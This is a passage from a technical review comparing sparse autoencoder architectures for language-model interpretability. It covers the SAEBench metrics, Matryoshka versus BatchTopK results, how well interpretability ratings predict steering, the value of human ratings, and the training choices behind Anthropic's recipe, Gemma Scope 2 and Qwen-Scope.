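| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology but leaves other knowledge intact | ReLU comparable to the others |

The absorption score is the share of a concept's signal that comes from the wrong latents. If the "starts with S" latent supplies 1 unit of the signal on the word "snake" and a latent for snakes supplies 3, the score for that word is 3/4.

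To test spurious correlation removal, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on biographies in which, for example, every professor is male and every nurse is female. The classifier therefore confuses profession with gender. They then turn off the 20 latents most relevant to gender and test the classifier on a balanced set:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy after removal} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{best achievable accuracy} - \text{accuracy before}}$$

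If accuracy rises from .65 to .80 and the best achievable is .95, the score is .5. (These accuracies are invented.)

Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka dictionaries with BatchTopK at an L0 of 40, also on Gemma 2 2B. The Matryoshka dictionaries led by 30% to 40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate | .05 | .49 |
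| Latents needed to represent each first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

A researcher who chose an architecture by its fidelity would have missed this advantage, because Karvonen and colleagues rank Matryoshka fifth of seven at an L0 below 100, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated. Automated ratings would not have shown it either, since Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka and BatchTopK latents scored about the same.

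The advantage is large, but the evidence for it isn't fully independent. Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the benchmark and the Matryoshka paper, and the Matryoshka loss was designed to reduce absorption, which is one of the benchmark's measures. The other measures are a stronger test because they involve different tasks. All of them are limited to concepts with labelled data, however, so they cover a small fraction of each dictionary.

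The advantage also depends on the sparsity level and the model. Matryoshka was often no better than other architectures above an L0 of 200, and it did not lead on spurious correlation removal in the smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for a fair test.

Matryoshka training also has drawbacks. It took about 50% longer in Bussmann and colleagues' experiments, which used five nested groups of latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says the method doesn't guarantee that the same valuable latents will reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

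The benchmark does little to separate the other new designs, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge.

### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

The October 2025 paper *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested whether SAEs with higher automated interpretability scores are also better for steering. Steering means changing a model's output by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations as it generates text. The study covered 90 SAEs, spanning five architectures (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU), six sparsity levels and three language models.

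The researchers steered with 100 latents from each SAE. A language model rated whether the resulting text expressed the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, each from 0 to 2. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one poor rating lowers it sharply.

The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between interpretability and steering was .298, with a 95% interval from .16 to .42. Tau is roughly the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time.

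Someone choosing an architecture usually compares dictionaries of similar sparsity. At matched sparsity, the average correlation between interpretability and steering performance was only .165, with an interval from −.03 to .36. This means the more interpretable SAE steered better about 58% of the time, so choosing by rating would give about one more correct choice in every 12 than a coin toss.

Even this figure doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Each sparsity level has 15 SAEs, five for each of three language models, so only 30 of its 105 pairs compare architectures on the same model. The other 75 compare SAEs from different models, and someone studying a particular model doesn't have to choose between those.

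Ratings may be more useful for sparse dictionaries. The correlation was .54 at an L0 of about 50, equivalent to 77% agreement, but it fell to .18 at an L0 of 160 and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. The result at 50 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .003), although it comes from only 15 SAEs.

The researchers also tried choosing latents specifically for steering. They amplified one latent at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Keeping the latents with the largest effects improved steering by 52.5% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among these latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering performance was about zero.

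Ratings can be accurate and still correlate weakly with steering, because reading a latent and steering with it are different uses. A person who wants to steer should test steering directly and choose latents for their effects. Readability still matters to anyone who wants to interpret the latents, however well they steer. The study used only automated ratings, so it doesn't show how well human ratings would predict steering. It also didn't include Matryoshka dictionaries.

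The link may be weak partly because raters see what activates a latent but not how it affects the model's output. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent that is active on words about cats but makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. A rater could correctly label it "cats" and still be surprised by the result of steering with it. Among latents whose inputs and outputs the paper's system could both explain reliably, 70.7% had inputs and outputs with different meanings.

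### The case for and against human ratings

Human ratings are worth keeping mainly because people have to read the latents. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on the Qwen team's public collection of dictionaries, describes a model that mixed Chinese into an answer to an English prompt. The team looked for latents that were highly active on the bad answer, found one for Chinese text, and stopped the mixing by suppressing it. This kind of debugging requires someone to be able to tell what the latent represents.

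Bussmann and colleagues call for a study of how interpretable people find Matryoshka latents, because their automated measures may not capture what matters to human readers. Karvonen and colleagues likewise say their benchmark may miss insights that researchers gain from examining latents by hand.

Benchmarks can also be misleading even when no one is trying to game them. In the first release of *SAEBench*, for example, dead latents probably made ReLU's absorption look low. Human ratings might not have exposed that error, but they are a useful second check because they go wrong for different reasons.

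Human checks of automated scores can be small. Liu and colleagues asked two researchers to rate explanations of 40 latents without seeing the automated scores or each other's ratings. Their ratings had rank correlations of .81 and .78 with the automated scores.

The first argument against relying on human ratings is that they are slow. At three minutes each, rating 1,000 latents would take a person 50 hours. Karvonen and colleagues' automated interpretability test scores the same number in about nine minutes, and their full benchmark takes 110 minutes per SAE on one consumer graphics card, after about two and a half hours of setup. McDougall and colleagues chose automated scoring over human raters for Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection, which covers every layer of five models.

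The other objections are that human ratings are noisy and that the gaps between good architectures are small. These are strong objections to ranking architectures by human rating, but weaker objections to using ratings as a veto, which only requires detecting a large drop in interpretability. They hardly apply to using human ratings to check an automated score.

### What recent releases chose

In January 2025, Anthropic published a training recipe that combines JumpReLU with a tanh penalty. With the dictionary's directions scaled to length one, the penalty is proportional to

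$$S = \sum_i \tanh(4 f_i)$$

Since tanh(4) is about .999, every latent with an activation of 1 or more adds almost 1 to the sum. The penalty is therefore close to a count of the active latents, but it still pushes weak activations toward zero during training. The recipe also adds a small penalty on inactive latents, which the team found "extremely helpful" for reducing the number of dead latents.

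This is the kind of penalty that had made latents hard to interpret in Anthropic's early 2024 dictionaries but not in its later ones. Rejecting a method because its latents are hard to interpret may therefore be justified only for a particular training setup, and researchers may need to repeat the test when the setup changes. The team cite no ratings for the January recipe and say they haven't extensively tested each of their choices. In the recipe's favour, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found that JumpReLU dictionaries trained this way on artificial data tended to settle near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalty strengths.

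McDougall and colleagues also chose JumpReLU for Gemma Scope 2. They describe it as slightly better than other approaches on the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, and they value being able to adapt its loss. One adaptation discourages very frequent latents. Another aims for a chosen sparsity $L^\star$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\,(L_0 - L^\star)^2$$

The standard JumpReLU penalty always decreases as L0 falls, so researchers have to find the right penalty strength by trial and error. A version that penalises both too much and too little sparsity gives JumpReLU much of a practical advantage that TopK already had, since a TopK user sets L0 directly by choosing $k$.

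The collection also uses Matryoshka training, which Google DeepMind (2025) says helps SAEs detect more useful concepts. But McDougall and colleagues list it as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs help resolve feature splitting. They are also "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" than about using SAEs on real problems. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that the team has given such research a lower priority.

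The Qwen team chose TopK, with 50 or 100 active latents per token, for dictionaries covering seven models. *Qwen-Scope*'s description of training gives no reason for choosing TopK over the alternatives. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, which covers some of the same model family, uses JumpReLU but doesn't list the activation function among its key differences from Qwen-Scope. It lists three: its dictionaries are for instruction-tuned models, while Qwen-Scope's Qwen3 dictionaries are for base models; they were trained on public data; and they cover attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream. For someone studying a Qwen3 model, these differences probably matter more than any difference in ratings between TopK and JumpReLU.
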